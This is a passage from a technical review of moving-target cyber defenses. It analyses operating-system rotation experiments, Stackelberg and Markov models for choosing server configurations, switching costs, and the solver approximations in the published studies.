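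These figures still favor the defender, because they assume the attacker can work only on the configuration in use. Much server software is public, so an attacker could install the other three configurations and study them too. An attacker who always works on an unbroken configuration will have broken 80% of the four after 40 days, rather than 63%. *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses* (Winterrose, Carter and colleagues, 2014) models attackers who plan this way, deciding in what order to invest in exploits for different platforms while the defender moves between the platforms on a schedule.

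### Experiments with changing operating systems

Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, tested a defense of this kind with real exploits. They used Talent, which moves a running program from one operating system to another. The program ran on four versions of Linux (CentOS, Debian, Fedora and Gentoo) and on FreeBSD, staying on each system for 40 to 60 seconds before moving to a different one at random.

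One exploit disabled Gentoo, and the other overloaded Fedora and CentOS. Neither worked on Debian or FreeBSD. One or both exploits became available at random times during a trial, and each struck all the systems in the pool at once, including the idle ones. Compromised systems stayed compromised, so the attacker regained control whenever the program moved to one of them. Okhravi and colleagues ran 300 trials of 15 minutes for each pool size from one to five, and measured how much of the time the attacker kept control for longer than a target time T.

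More systems reduced the attacker's success when T was above 120 seconds but increased it when T was between 60 and 120 seconds. Okhravi and colleagues write that they first suspected a mistake in the data.

This is because a larger pool is more likely to contain at least one vulnerable system and less likely to contain only vulnerable ones. The table gives both probabilities for a pool drawn at random from five systems, three of which are vulnerable.

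| Systems in the pool | Attacker needs control only once, briefly | Attacker needs control without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% |
| 3 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 or 5 | 100% | 0% |

Most targets lie between these extremes. With all five systems in use, an attacker who needs control for slightly longer than one stay must get two vulnerable systems in a row. The first is vulnerable with probability 3/5. The program never picks the same system twice in a row, so the next is vulnerable with probability 2/4, and the attacker succeeds 30% of the time. Each further stay the attacker needs halves that probability. As expected, the measured success rates dropped in steps at about 60, 120 and 180 seconds. A simulation of this Markov chain closely reproduced the measurements.

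A low success rate is little protection if a single success does permanent damage. Okhravi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who needs uninterrupted control for a certain time to crash a satellite. If the next system is chosen at random, a long enough run of vulnerable systems will eventually come up. With three of five systems vulnerable, a run of three takes 11.5 stays on average, which is less than ten minutes at 50 seconds a stay.

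When the attacker needs a certain total amount of control, the defender may do better with fewer systems. Suppose the attacker wins by holding the program for more than half the time. If the defender uses all five systems, the attacker holds it for 60% of the time and is certain to win. If the defender uses only two, picked at random, the attacker wins only if both are vulnerable, which has a 30% probability.

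Okhravi and colleagues also tried wiping each idle system and reinstalling it before its next use. The attacker then never kept control for more than 60 seconds, even when they relaunched the exploits every 20 seconds on average. Reinstalling removes the intruder but leaves the bug, so an attacker who needs only a few seconds of control still succeeds on every vulnerable system. Reinstalling therefore does not justify drawing a new attack time of several days for a system that the attacker already knows how to break.

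In a companion study, *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity*, Carter, Okhravi and Riordan (2014) explicitly assume that once the attacker has exploited a platform, it stays vulnerable and the next attack on it needs no preparation. They simulated an attacker who needs three consecutive intervals of control. In each of 500 trials, they chose one of the five systems at random to be vulnerable, and made each of the others vulnerable with a probability equal to its code similarity to the first.

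When the program moved at random among all five systems, the attacker succeeded in 79% of trials. When it always moved to the system least similar to the previous two, the attacker succeeded in 2%. This rule soon settles into a fixed rotation of three systems, which are FreeBSD, Fedora and Debian according to the published similarity scores. The attacker can win only if all three are vulnerable, and FreeBSD's similarity to each of the others is below 4%. The rotation is predictable, but this does not help the attacker in this simulation because it strikes every system at once.

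The 2% figure depends heavily on using code similarity as the probability of a shared vulnerability, and Carter and colleagues admit that the two do not map directly. The program was on a vulnerable system 49% of the time with the fixed rotation and 54% of the time with random moves, so the fixed rotation is almost no better than random moves against an attacker who needs control only for a moment.

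Running several systems at once does not necessarily solve this problem. Okhravi and colleagues ran the program on three systems at once and took a majority vote. With three of five systems vulnerable, seven of the ten possible trios have a vulnerable majority, so an attacker with a short target succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 60% for a single system. Evans and colleagues describe a more promising version, in which two copies of a program receive the same input but use memory addresses that do not overlap. An exploit that relies on a particular address can work in at most one copy, so the copies behave differently and reveal the attack. The addresses do not need to be secret, so learning them does not help the attacker, but the defender has to process every request twice.

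### How many attacks need lasting control

Supporters of platform switching can reply that many real attacks need the attacker to stay in control, for example to keep a service offline for hours or to copy a large amount of data through a slow connection. Okhravi and colleagues include slow data theft among the attacks that the technique can significantly protect against.

This is right if an interruption makes the attacker lose progress. Some attacks recover an encryption key gradually by measuring a system's behavior from outside, and if the key changes with each session, an interrupted attack has to start again. But in data theft, the attacker keeps whatever they have copied. With three of five systems vulnerable and no repairs, the attacker can copy data 60% of the time, however often the program moves. Switching would stop the theft only if setting up the connection took longer than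 the attacker usually keeps control.

Attackers also need time if they arrive without a working exploit. This may explain why rotation has done well in penetration tests, including those in *Multiple OS rotational environment an implemented Moving Target Defense* (2014), which used a network scanner, a commercial tool and manual attacks. A scan can go out of date before the attacker acts on it, whereas Okhravi and colleagues gave their attacker exploits that worked immediately. More movement may still do harm, however. Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, built two mathematical models of a moving-target defense, and in both, some ranges of settings make the protected system less secure.

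## Choosing the next configuration: independent draws and Markov switching

In the experiments with operating systems, a program moved at random or by a fixed rule, and neither method accounted for the cost of each move. A defender can instead use the damage attackers could do in each configuration and the cost of switching to calculate how often to use each one. The simplest such policy draws every configuration from the same probabilities, regardless of which one ran before. A Markov policy has a separate set of probabilities for each current configuration, so the defender can favor moves with lower switching costs or keep the current configuration more often.

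### A web application with four configurations

In *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016), Vadlamudi, Sengupta and colleagues modeled moving-target defense as a Bayesian Stackelberg game, which to their knowledge no one had done before. In an example without switching costs, choosing configurations with the calculated probabilities gave the defender an average reward of 1.14, compared with −0.50 for using every configuration equally often. Sengupta and colleagues then added switching costs and applied the game to a working web application, which Sengupta and Kambhampati later reused to test learned policies.

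This is the earlier example with two languages and two databases, and the team's software converts the application between versions automatically. The experts who wrote that software set the switching costs by hand, on a scale from 0 to 10. The cost of switching between two configurations is the same in both directions, and the cost of keeping the current one is zero.

| What changes | Move | Switching cost |
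|---|---|---|
| Language only | between PHP and Python, with either database | 2 |
| Database only | between MySQL and PostgreSQL, running Python | 5 |
| Database only | between MySQL and PostgreSQL, running PHP | 6 |
| Both | between (Python, MySQL) and (PHP, PostgreSQL) | 9 |
| Both | between (PHP, MySQL) and (Python, PostgreSQL) | 10 |

Changing the language takes little work because the defender mostly has to send traffic to a different server. The database takes more work to change because the defender has to restructure the data and copy it across.

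The attacks come from the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws, and cover January 2013 to August 2016. Security experts give each flaw an impact score and a base score, both from 0 to 10. The defender's loss from a successful attack is the impact score, and the attacker's gain is the base score, which also counts how easy the attack is. There are three attacker types.

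| Attacker type | Skill ratings | Probability | Attacks available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie (an amateur) | PHP 4, MySQL 4 | 15% | 34 |
| Database hacker | MySQL 10, PostgreSQL 8 | 35% | 269 |
| Mainstream hacker | Python 4, PHP 6, MySQL 5 | 50% | 48 |

An attacker can use an attack only if their skill rating is at least as high as the attack's exploitability score. This rule seems backwards, because easier attacks, such as those that need no account on the system, score higher in Sengupta and colleagues' formula, so the script kiddie can use only the harder ones.

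Each type knows the defender's probabilities and picks the single attack with the highest expected gain, or does not attack. Let x_i be the probability of configuration i, P_t the probability of attacker type t, and D_ti the defender's loss when that type's chosen attack meets configuration i. The defender then minimizes

Σ_t P_t Σ_i D_ti x_i + w Σ_i Σ_j m_ij x_i x_j.

The second part is the expected switching cost. With independent draws, the server runs configuration i on one turn and j on the next with probability x_i x_j. The expected cost per turn is 2 × ½ × ½ × 2 = 1 if the server uses each of the two PostgreSQL configurations half the time, and 4.25 if it uses all four configurations equally. Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in a longer paper with the same title as the first, write that the right weight w depends on the application and that they hope a bank would set it low.

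The best strategy was an even split between the two PostgreSQL configurations. With it, the defender loses 3.25 per turn to attacks, compared with 5 when using all four configurations equally. The solver returned the same strategy for every w from 0 to 1, because this pair also has the lowest switching cost.

The defender never changes the database, so a database hacker with a working PostgreSQL exploit succeeds every time, whichever language is running. The only comparison is with equal use of all four configurations, which doesn't show how much of the gain comes from moving and how much from dropping MySQL. A comparison with a server that always runs (Python, PostgreSQL) would have settled this. Fixing one well-chosen vulnerability also helped, reducing the total from about 3.5 to 2.4 with w at 0.2.

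The strategy is fairly robust to wrong guesses about who is attacking. Sengupta and colleagues varied the probability of each attacker type from zero to twice its assumed value. On average, the calculated strategy did 6% worse than the best strategy for the true probabilities, while using all four configurations equally did 88% worse. Only underestimating the probability of script kiddies made much difference.

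### How the solver approximates the switching cost

The products x_i x_j make the problem non-convex, so a solver can stop at an answer that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Sengupta and colleagues replace each product with a new variable z_ij, which must satisfy only linear conditions. Each z_ij lies between zero and the smaller of x_i and x_j, row i of z adds up to x_i, and column j adds up to x_j. The first condition comes from a standard technique, the McCormick envelope.

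These conditions are too loose. A solver can set every z_ii to x_i and every other z_ij to zero, which makes the switching cost zero for any x. Since z_ij is the probability of running configuration i on one turn and j on the next, this solution describes a defender who never moves. However, the first part of the formula still includes the benefit of moving unpredictably.

The solver behind the published results must have worked differently, because those results change with the switching cost. When Sengupta and colleagues raised the cost of moving between the two PostgreSQL configurations from 2 to 10, the solver changed to using all four configurations equally once w reached 0.4. With exact costs it should not have done so at any w, because the PostgreSQL pair costs 3.25 + 5w, which is always less than the 5 + 5.25w for equal use.

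Fixing every z_ii at zero, so that the server must always switch, reproduces the published figure. The PostgreSQL pair then costs 3.25 + 10w and equal use costs 5 + 5.5w, and the two are equal at w = 0.39. The solver probably used this constraint, which would also explain why it returned an even split between the two MySQL configurations for w near 2, since their switching cost was the lowest. A server that never changes has no switching cost, but the solver apparently could not return that solution, so the test case cannot be used to determine when a defender should stop switching.

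Sengupta and colleagues also acknowledge that their strategy suits the first deployment, but that afterward the defender knows which configuration is running and the cost of switching from it to each of the others. They suggest solving the optimization problem again on every turn, with Σ_j m_ij x_j as the switching cost from the current configuration i. This needs no approximation, but it accounts for only the next turn.

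### What independent draws cannot express

Suppose a defender uses each of two configurations half the time. With independent draws, the server switches every second turn on average. A Markov policy can keep the same split but switch only every tenth turn on average, which reduces the switching cost to a fifth. But an attacker who saw the last configuration can then guess the next one correctly 90% of the time instead of 50%.

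If a correct guess costs the defender 1 and a change costs c, a policy that changes with probability s (up to one half) costs

(1 − s) + cs = 1 − (1 − c)s

per turn. This is a straight line in s, so the best policy is always at one end. If c is below 1, the defender should change half the time, which independent draws can do. If c is above 1, the defender should never change. Changing every tenth turn is never better than both. At c = 0.5 it costs 0.95, against 0.75 for changing half the time and 1 for never changing.

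Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2021), in *Repeated Games with Switching Costs*, prove this for every zero-sum game in which both players have two actions, even when switching in one direction costs more than switching back. They count the switching cost as a gain for the attacker, which makes the game zero-sum.

With three or more configurations, a Markov policy can do better than independent draws. In one example from the paper, there are three hiding places, getting caught costs 1, 2 or 3 depending on the place, and any move costs c. Both kinds of policy use all three places when c is small and stay in the first when c is large. For c between 0.71 and 0.78, the best Markov policy makes every move except the one from the first place to the third. According to the paper's formulas, its cost is at most 0.6% lower than that of the best independent draws, although the accompanying text gives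 a gap about three times as large.

In another of their examples, the saving is much larger. Four configurations form a ring in which moving to the next one is free and every other move costs c. The attacker has two exploits, and each works against two opposite configurations. A defender who stays or takes the free move with equal probability loses 0.5 per turn and has no switching costs. Independent draws cannot avoid the moves that cost c, and at c = 1 the best of them loses 0.75 per turn. Choosing the next configuration based on the current one is therefore most useful when some moves cost much less than others.

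### The transition-table model

*A Stackelberg Game and Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) defines the defender's policy as a table of transition probabilities p_ij, with one row for each current configuration. Some moves may be impossible. On each turn, the defender moves or stays, and the attacker chooses one configuration to attack. If the attacker guesses correctly, the defender loses 1, in addition to any switching cost.

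As in Li and colleagues' model, the attacker knows the whole policy and always learns the previous configuration. The attacker's best guess is therefore the most likely next configuration, and the expected loss is its probability. The defender minimizes this loss plus the switching cost, with later turns discounted by β.

Let C(j) be the lowest total cost from configuration j onwards. Moving from i to j costs m_ij now and leaves a discounted future cost of βC(j), so the total cost of that continuation is v = m_ij + βC(j). Staying at i is also a continuation. By Proposition 1, the best row gives equal probability to the k lowest-cost continuations and zero to the others.

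The probabilities are equal because only the largest one affects the attacker's success. Once the defender accepts a certain maximum probability, they can give that much to each continuation in order of increasing cost without raising the expected loss. The last continuation gets whatever probability remains. The total cost is piecewise linear in this maximum, so the best policy is at a breakpoint, where every continuation used gets the full maximum.

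If the defender chooses with equal probability among k continuations that cost v₁, …, v_k, the total is (1 + v₁ + … + v_k)/k. Adding another continuation lowers this total as long as its cost is below the total. Suppose the continuations cost 0 (staying put), 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5, and later turns don't count. Using the first two gives a total of 0.6, and adding the third would raise it to about 0.63.

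| Continuations used | Chance of a correct guess | Average switching cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The defender stays half the time and makes the lowest-cost move half the time, for a total cost of 0.6. The third continuation costs 0.7, more than this total, so adding it would raise the total.

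When later turns count, the move with the lowest immediate cost is not always the best. Feng and colleagues give an example with ten configurations and β = 0.5. From configuration 5, moving to configuration 7 costs 0.30 and moving to configuration 2 costs 0.39, but of these two moves, the best policy uses only the one to configuration 2. Configuration 7 has few low-cost moves out of it, so its future cost is 1.52, compared with 0.86 for configuration 2. Adding the discounted future cost to the cost of the move gives 1.06 for configuration 7 and 0.82 for configuration 2.

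To find the future costs, the defender starts with a guess of zero for every C(j), calculates the best row for each configuration, updates the costs and repeats. Each round is quick because, by the proposition, it only requires sorting the continuations by cost. In contrast, Tsodikovich and colleagues note that finding the best independent draws in their game is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves large cases quickly. If the defender's policy depends on both players' last moves, the time needed to find the best commitment may grow exponentially with the number of targets, according to *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*.

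Feng and colleagues' method also applies to the web application's switching costs. Dividing those costs by ten puts them on a scale where 1 is the worst possible loss from an attack. If every correct guess causes a loss of 1, directly calculating the lowest average cost per turn gives this policy.

| Running now | Best next turn |
|---|---|
| PHP with either database | stay or change the language, half each |
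| Python with either database | stay, change the language or change the database, a third each |

The defender never changes the language and the database at once. Switching from (PHP, MySQL) to (Python, PostgreSQL) costs 10 directly but 7 through (Python, MySQL), and with independent draws the defender would often incur the higher cost. Still, the policy costs 0.58 per turn, just 3% less than the 0.60 for an even split between two configurations that share a database.

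This calculation also shows a weakness of the model, which assumes that every attack works against exactly one configuration. In the real application, a MySQL exploit works with both languages, so the low-cost switches that this policy favors would not stop it.

### When to stay and when to move

The model has an exact solution if every configuration can move to K others and each move costs the same amount, c. All configurations then have the same future cost, C. Staying costs βC and moving costs c + βC. Using only the first of these gives a total of 1 + βC, so moving helps only if c is below 1. If it does help, adding each further configuration helps too, because the total stays above c + βC. The defender therefore chooses among all K + 1 options with equal probability, and

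C = (1 + Kc)/(K + 1) + βC, or C = (1 + Kc)/((1 − β)(1 + K)).

If c is above 1, the defender never moves and C = 1/(1 − β). With K = 3, c = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the total cost is 1.25 if the defender moves and 2 if it stays. The discount factor β affects both totals but not the threshold.

As the cost of a move, c, rises, the frequency of moves stays constant until c reaches a threshold, then drops to zero. With three other configurations available, the defender moves on 75% of turns at any cost below 1 and never moves at any cost above 1. The choice hardly matters close to the threshold. At c = 0.99, moving on 75% of turns saves less than 1% compared with never moving.

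If moves differ in cost, the defender gives up moves one at a time as c rises. Tsodikovich and colleagues prove that in their zero-sum games the best policy stays the same over ranges of c and changes only at a limited number of thresholds. A rough estimate of the switching cost is therefore often enough to find the best policy.

When costs are equal and no moves are forbidden, the best policy picks each configuration with equal probability, regardless of which one is running. This is an independent draw, so the full transition table has no advantage in this case.

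### When the attacker's information is out of date

The sudden stop at c = 1 depends on the attacker always knowing the previous configuration. *Security from the Adversary’s Inertia* (2018) starts from the usual argument for independent draws, that knowing the current configuration should not help anyone predict the next. But an attacker needs time to prepare an attack and may not see configuration changes during that time. If so, the defender can keep the same configuration more often without becoming much more predictable.

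The proposed policy keeps the current configuration with probability r and otherwise draws from the usual probabilities. This lowers the switching cost by the fraction r, while the correlation between the current configuration and the one k turns later falls to r^k. In an example with k = 3 and r = 0.149, the switching cost falls by 14.9% and the expected damage rises by 0.04%. The total cost falls by only 0.7% because switching was a small part of it.

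Old information has a larger effect in the example with two configurations. If the server changes every tenth turn on average, an attacker whose information is ten turns old guesses right 55% of the time instead of 90%. With c = 0.5, the defender's total cost is then 0.60, compared with 0.75 for independent draws.

Even a short delay removes the sudden stop. If the attacker knows only the configuration from two turns ago, the chance of a correct guess is (1 − s)² + s². The best probability of changing is then

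s = ½ − c/4,

which falls steadily from one half when moves are free to zero when c reaches 2. At c = 1, the defender should change on a quarter of turns. A defender who can hide the current configuration for even a turn or two should therefore usually move less often when moves are cheap, and should not stop as soon as c passes 1.

### More options or cheaper moves

Each additional option helps less than the one before. The table gives the total cost C for equal switching costs of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5.

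| Other configurations within reach (K) | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 1.13 |
| 15 | 1.06 |
| unlimited | 1.00 |

The defender's cost cannot fall below 1 here because a defender with very many options incurs the switching cost on almost every turn. Feng and colleagues advise adding options when there are few and lowering the switching cost when there are already many. With 15 other configurations, doubling the number of options barely reduces the defender's cost, to 1.03, while halving the switching cost reduces it to 0.59.

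The total number of configurations does not appear in the formula. A defender with four configurations that can all reach each other does better than one with eight that can each reach only two others (1.25 against 1.33 in the same example). When the attacker retained knowledge, every additional configuration helped because the attacker had to break each one separately, but here the attacker can already break all of them and only has to guess which one is running.

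Feng and colleagues checked these results on randomly generated networks of permitted moves. In networks of 128 configurations with a switching cost of 0.5, the defender's cost fell sharply with the first few options per configuration and then leveled off. The cost was lower when every configuration had the same number of options than in random networks with the same average, because having fewer options than average raises the cost more than having extra options lowers it. When they kept the average at eight options and increased the network from 40 to 1,000 configurations, the cost hardly changed.

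They also compared the best policy with two simpler rules on 100 random networks of 50 configurations, with unequal switching costs. One rule chose among the permitted options with equal probability, and the other made expensive moves less likely. The best policy had clearly lower costs than both, especially when moves were expensive. The rule that took costs into account sometimes did worse than the one that ignored them.

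All of these results are for a fixed turn length, which affects c because c compares the cost of a change with the loss from one compromised turn. For the earlier web server, each change costs $1,000, each hour of compromise costs $500, and three other configurations are available.

| Length of a turn | c | Best policy | Average cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | never move | $500 |
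| 3 hours | 0.67 | move every 4 hours on average | $375 |
| 24 hours | 0.08 | move every 32 hours on average | $156 |

Longer turns always look better for the defender in this model, because the attacker gets only one guess per turn however long it lasts. In reality, an attacker with a whole day could try all four configurations. A defender therefore cannot use this model to choose the length of a turn. Choosing both the length and the next configuration requires a model in which attacks take time.

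## Choosing where to move and when to move together

Li and Zheng add random attack times to the transition table of Feng and colleagues, so the defender chooses both the next configuration and the length of each period. *Towards Cost-Effective Moving Target Defense Against DDoS and Covert Channel Attacks* had already treated timing alone, as the problem of choosing when to switch to minimize the long-term cost rate. In 2020, Li and colleagues extended the joint model to several attacker types and tested it on the web application with four configurations.

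### One period of the game

When configuration i's period ends, the defender draws the next configuration j with probability p_ij, incurs a switching cost m_ij, and keeps j for a period of length τ_i. The attacker knows i and τ_i but has to guess j, and gains nothing until the next change if the guess is wrong. If the guess is right, the attack takes a random time ξ_j, and the attacker then holds the system for any time left in the period.

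Let h_ij = E(τ_i − ξ_j)⁺ be the expected time left after a correct guess of j. The attacker picks the configuration with the largest p_ij h_ij. With a loss of 1 per unit of time, the defender's expected cost for the period is

c(i) = max_j p_ij h_ij + Σ_j p_ij m_ij.

For example, suppose the next period lasts 10 days and the defender has two configurations, one that takes 5 days to break on average and one that takes 20. With exponential attack times, a correct guess gives the attacker an average of 5.7 days of control with the first configuration and 2.1 days with the second. If the defender picks each with equal probability, the attacker does best by guessing the first and holds the system for 2.8 days on average. If the defender instead picks the first with probability 0.27, either guess gives the attacker an average of 1.5 days, a reduction of almost half.

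Over many periods, the defender minimizes total cost divided by total time:

C = lim [c(s₀) + … + c(s_N)] / [τ_s₀ + … + τ_s_N],

where s₀, s₁, … are the configurations the system passes through and N grows without limit. With a single configuration and an attacker who always guesses correctly, this becomes the earlier formula for C(τ).

The length of a period depends on the configuration the defender is leaving, not the one that will run during it. A defender who draws between a configuration that takes a day to break and one that takes a month must keep whichever is drawn for the same length of time. Li and Zheng chose this rule to simplify the problem and left the alternatives to later work. Li and colleagues argue that the transition probabilities already reflect the differences between destinations, and that the rule keeps the problem a semi-Markov decision process. The rule is still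 a limitation, because one of the main reasons to vary the periods is to keep configurations that are hard to break in place longer.

### Finding the best policy

Standard methods for Markov decision processes require time steps of equal length, so both papers first convert the problem. Let γ be the length of a step, no longer than the shortest period allowed. Each step at i has cost c(i)/τ_i, the cost per unit of time. The converted process moves from i to another configuration j with probability γp_ij/τ_i and otherwise stays at i. A longer period gives a lower probability of leaving at each step, so under every policy the converted process spends the same share of time in each configuration as the original and has the same long-run average cost.

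Suppose a defender alternates between A and B. The period after A lasts 2 days and costs 3 in total, and the period after B lasts 8 days and costs 4, so the average cost is 7/10 = 0.7 per day. When the process is converted to one-day steps, A costs 1.5 per step and ends at each step with probability 1/2, while B costs 0.5 per step and ends with probability 1/8. The converted process spends 20% of its steps at A and 80% at B, so its average cost is the same: 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 per day.

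Value iteration then calculates V_t(i), the lowest expected cost of t steps starting from configuration i, for t = 1, 2, and so on, with V₀ = 0. In each round, the algorithm chooses the probabilities and the period for every configuration to minimize the cost of one step plus the expected value of V_{t−1} at the next configuration. After enough rounds, one more step adds nearly the same amount from every starting point, and this amount is the best average cost. For the alternating defender, who has no choices to make, the first round adds 1.5 at A and 0.5 at B, the second adds 1.0 and 0.63, and the fourth adds 0.74 and 0.69, with both sequences approaching 0.7.

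Choosing the probabilities and the period together is hard because each affects the value of the other. The algorithm therefore tries every period on a grid, finds the best probabilities for each, and keeps the best combination. A finer grid gives a better answer but takes longer.

To find the best probabilities for a fixed period in the 2019 model, the defender sorts the possible destinations by the cost of the move plus the future cost from there, as in Feng and colleagues' model. Li and Zheng prove that the best policy uses a certain number of the lowest-cost destinations, each with a probability proportional to 1/h_ij, and gives all the others the smallest probability allowed. The chosen destinations were equally likely in Feng and colleagues' model, but here the defender uses easy targets less often, so that the attacker has no reason to prefer one guess over another. The time needed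 to compute these probabilities for n configurations grows only slightly faster than n².

### Attacker types and abandoned configurations

The 2020 model has several attacker types, each with its own list of attacks, and one attack can work against several configurations. The attacker's gain also no longer has to equal the defender's loss. In the notation used for independent draws, the cost of a period becomes

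c(i) = Σ_t P_t Σ_j p_ij h_tij D_tj + w Σ_j p_ij m_ij,

where D_tj is the loss per unit of time when the attack chosen by type t meets configuration j, and h_tij is the expected time for which that attack holds j. If an attack does not work against j, its attack time is infinite and h_tij is zero. As Li and colleagues point out, the Bayesian Stackelberg game of Sengupta and colleagues is a special case, in which every period has length 1, attacks take no time, and the next configuration does not depend on the current one.

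Sorting no longer finds the best probabilities, since each attacker type may switch attacks when the probabilities change. The solver instead uses a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each attack has a variable that is 1 if its attacker type uses it and 0 otherwise, and each type's variables add up to 1. Other constraints ensure that the attack marked 1 has the highest expected gain on the type's list. The solver searches for the transition probabilities with the lowest cost, given these responses.

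This takes far more computation than sorting. With four configurations and 26 possible periods, each round of value iteration requires solving 104 such programs. The web application's three attacker types can respond with 439,008 combinations of attacks, but the program makes it unnecessary to check each one.

The 2020 model also lets the defender stop using a configuration entirely. In 2019, Li and Zheng required every transition probability to be at least a small positive number, which kept every configuration in use. Without this requirement, the long-run cost could depend on where the system starts, and value iteration might fail. They considered the restriction harmless because leaving configurations unused "is unlikely to happen in practice as it reduces the attacker's uncertainty".

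The restriction matters more as the number of configurations grows. The minimum probability in the simulations was 0.01, so a defender with 30 configurations who would rather stay still has to move after 29% of periods.

Li and colleagues replace the restriction with the weaker condition that the defender can get from any configuration to any other. The best average cost is then the same from every starting point, even if the best policy never returns to some configurations. They prove that value iteration eventually finds a policy whose average cost is within any chosen margin of the best, apart from the error due to the grid. They used a margin of 0.1 in their experiments.

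### Simulations with 5 to 30 configurations

Li and Zheng tested the 2019 model on random data, with exponential attack times and 100 trials per setting. They compared it with two simpler policies, each using the fixed period that works best for it. Both policies choose the next configuration independently of the current one. Random sampling draws every configuration with equal probability, while proportional sampling draws a configuration less often if an attacker can hold it for longer. The paper's description of proportional sampling states the opposite relationship, but the formula is clear.

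In the first test, switching costs ranged from 0 to 1.5 and mean attack times from 1 to 2. The costs of all three policies fell as the number of configurations rose from 5 to 30, and the optimized policy improved much faster than the others. Li and Zheng attribute the overall decrease to the attacker's greater uncertainty. The growing gap probably has more to do with switching costs, because a policy that can choose its moves benefits from having more options. Under random sampling, the switching cost averages about 0.75 per change regardless of the number of configurations, while the lowest of n random switching costs averages about 0.25 when n is 5 and 0.05 when n is 30.

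The other two tests used ten configurations. When attack times became longer, all the costs fell and the optimized policy's lead grew, because switching then made up most of the total cost. Proportional sampling did about as well as the optimized policy when switching costs were nearly equal, but fell further behind it when they varied more around the same mean.

The settings of these tests favor long periods more than the results show. In the test with longer attack times, every change cost at least 0.5, and the mean attack time was never above 3. If a defender uses ten configurations equally, the attacker guesses correctly one time in ten, so forcing the attacker to start again saves at most 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. This is less than the cost of any change, so random sampling must always have chosen the longest period allowed. Without that limit, the best policy would have been to pick one of the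 ten configurations at random and keep it forever, at a cost of 0.1 per unit of time.

That policy looks good only because the attacker gets one guess per period in Feng and colleagues' model. Adding attack times to the model does not remove this weakness.

### The web application with fixed turns

Li and colleagues first ran their model on the web application with turns of length 1 and attacks that take no time, to compare it directly with independent draws. They took the attackers' gains and the defender's losses from the same vulnerability scores that Sengupta and colleagues used, and added an update cost of 2 to every switching cost. A defender who keeps the same configuration therefore still incurs a cost of 2w per turn. They raised w from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.1.

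| Cost weight w | Markov policy | Independent draws, as their solver chose them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | close to an even split between the two PostgreSQL configurations | an even split between the two PostgreSQL configurations |
| 0.4 to 1.5 | moves to (PHP, PostgreSQL) and stays there | moves among three or four configurations |
| 1.6 to 2.5 | at the highest weights, takes a cheaper route from MySQL to PostgreSQL | an even split between the two MySQL configurations |

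At weights of 0.4 and above, (PHP, PostgreSQL) is an absorbing configuration. Some probabilities in the other configurations still change as the weight rises further. Li and colleagues present these changes as an advantage over independent draws, but the changes affect only the first few turns, not the long-run average cost.

An absorbing configuration removes all the benefits of a moving-target defense. The attacker knows which configuration is running, and because attacks take no time in this experiment, an update does not keep the attacker out even briefly. The defender loses as much to attacks as with a server that never changes, and loses another 2w per turn to useless updates, which the model does not allow the defender to skip.

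The weight w at which the defender stops moving gives a rough estimate of how much moving reduced the attack loss. An even split between the PostgreSQL configurations loses 3.25 per turn to attacks in Sengupta and colleagues' results, and costs another 7w for moves and updates. Staying in one of them costs 2w plus an unknown attack loss. The defender prefers to move at w = 0.3 and to stay at w = 0.4, so the attack loss from staying must be between about 4.75 and 5.25. Moving thus reduced the attack loss by roughly a third, which Sengupta and colleagues' own comparison could not show.

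The switching costs in this experiment also differ from the original ones. Changing the language while running PostgreSQL originally cost 2, which would be 4 with the update, but Li and colleagues list it as 12. That figure matches the variant in which Sengupta and colleagues raised the cost to 10 to see how the solver would respond. With the original cost, an even split would cost 3.25 + 3w, and the defender would keep moving until w reached somewhere between 1.5 and 2. The early stop at w = 0.4 therefore depends largely on one entry in the cost table.

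### How much of the lead is real

Li and colleagues report substantially lower costs for their Markov policy than for independent draws, and they attribute the difference to the absorbing configuration. They argue that independent draws could stay in one configuration only by giving it a probability of 1, which would remove all of the attacker's uncertainty. However, an absorbing configuration also removes that uncertainty, and a defender who draws (PHP, PostgreSQL) with probability 1 on every turn has the same long-run cost as the Markov policy. Below a weight of 0.4, the two methods choose almost the same policy. Independent draws, solved correctly, would therefore have come close to matching the Markov policy both there and over the range where it stays in (PHP, PostgreSQL).

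Sengupta and colleagues' method did worse because of its solver. Li and colleagues ran it with the original program, which approximates the probability of running one configuration and then another. When they varied the update cost from 0 to 6 with w = 1, the calculated cost of independent draws did not change. It should have risen by at least 1.5, because the same configuration comes up twice in a row on at least a quarter of turns. Li and colleagues attribute this to the approximation.

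The flat result is to be expected if the solver never allows a configuration to repeat, the constraint that reproduced Sengupta and colleagues' figures in the previous section. Under the same constraint, with Li and colleagues' costs, the solver should abandon the even split at w = 0.39, and it did so between 0.3 and 0.4. At w = 0.4, the solver's choice of all four configurations costs 7.9 per turn when calculated exactly, while staying in (PHP, PostgreSQL), which this constraint rules out, costs about 5.8.

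Markov policies can still have an advantage when a few moves have much lower switching costs than the rest. But the web application is a poor test of that advantage, because it has only four configurations and the even split already avoids most of the moves with high switching costs.

### When the defender also chooses the period

In the second experiment, the defender could choose any period from 0.1 to 2.6 in steps of 0.1. Attack times were exponentially distributed, with a mean of 1 divided by the vulnerability's exploitability score. This conversion from score to time needs separate scrutiny. Li and colleagues gave both rival policies the best fixed period instead of turns of length 1.

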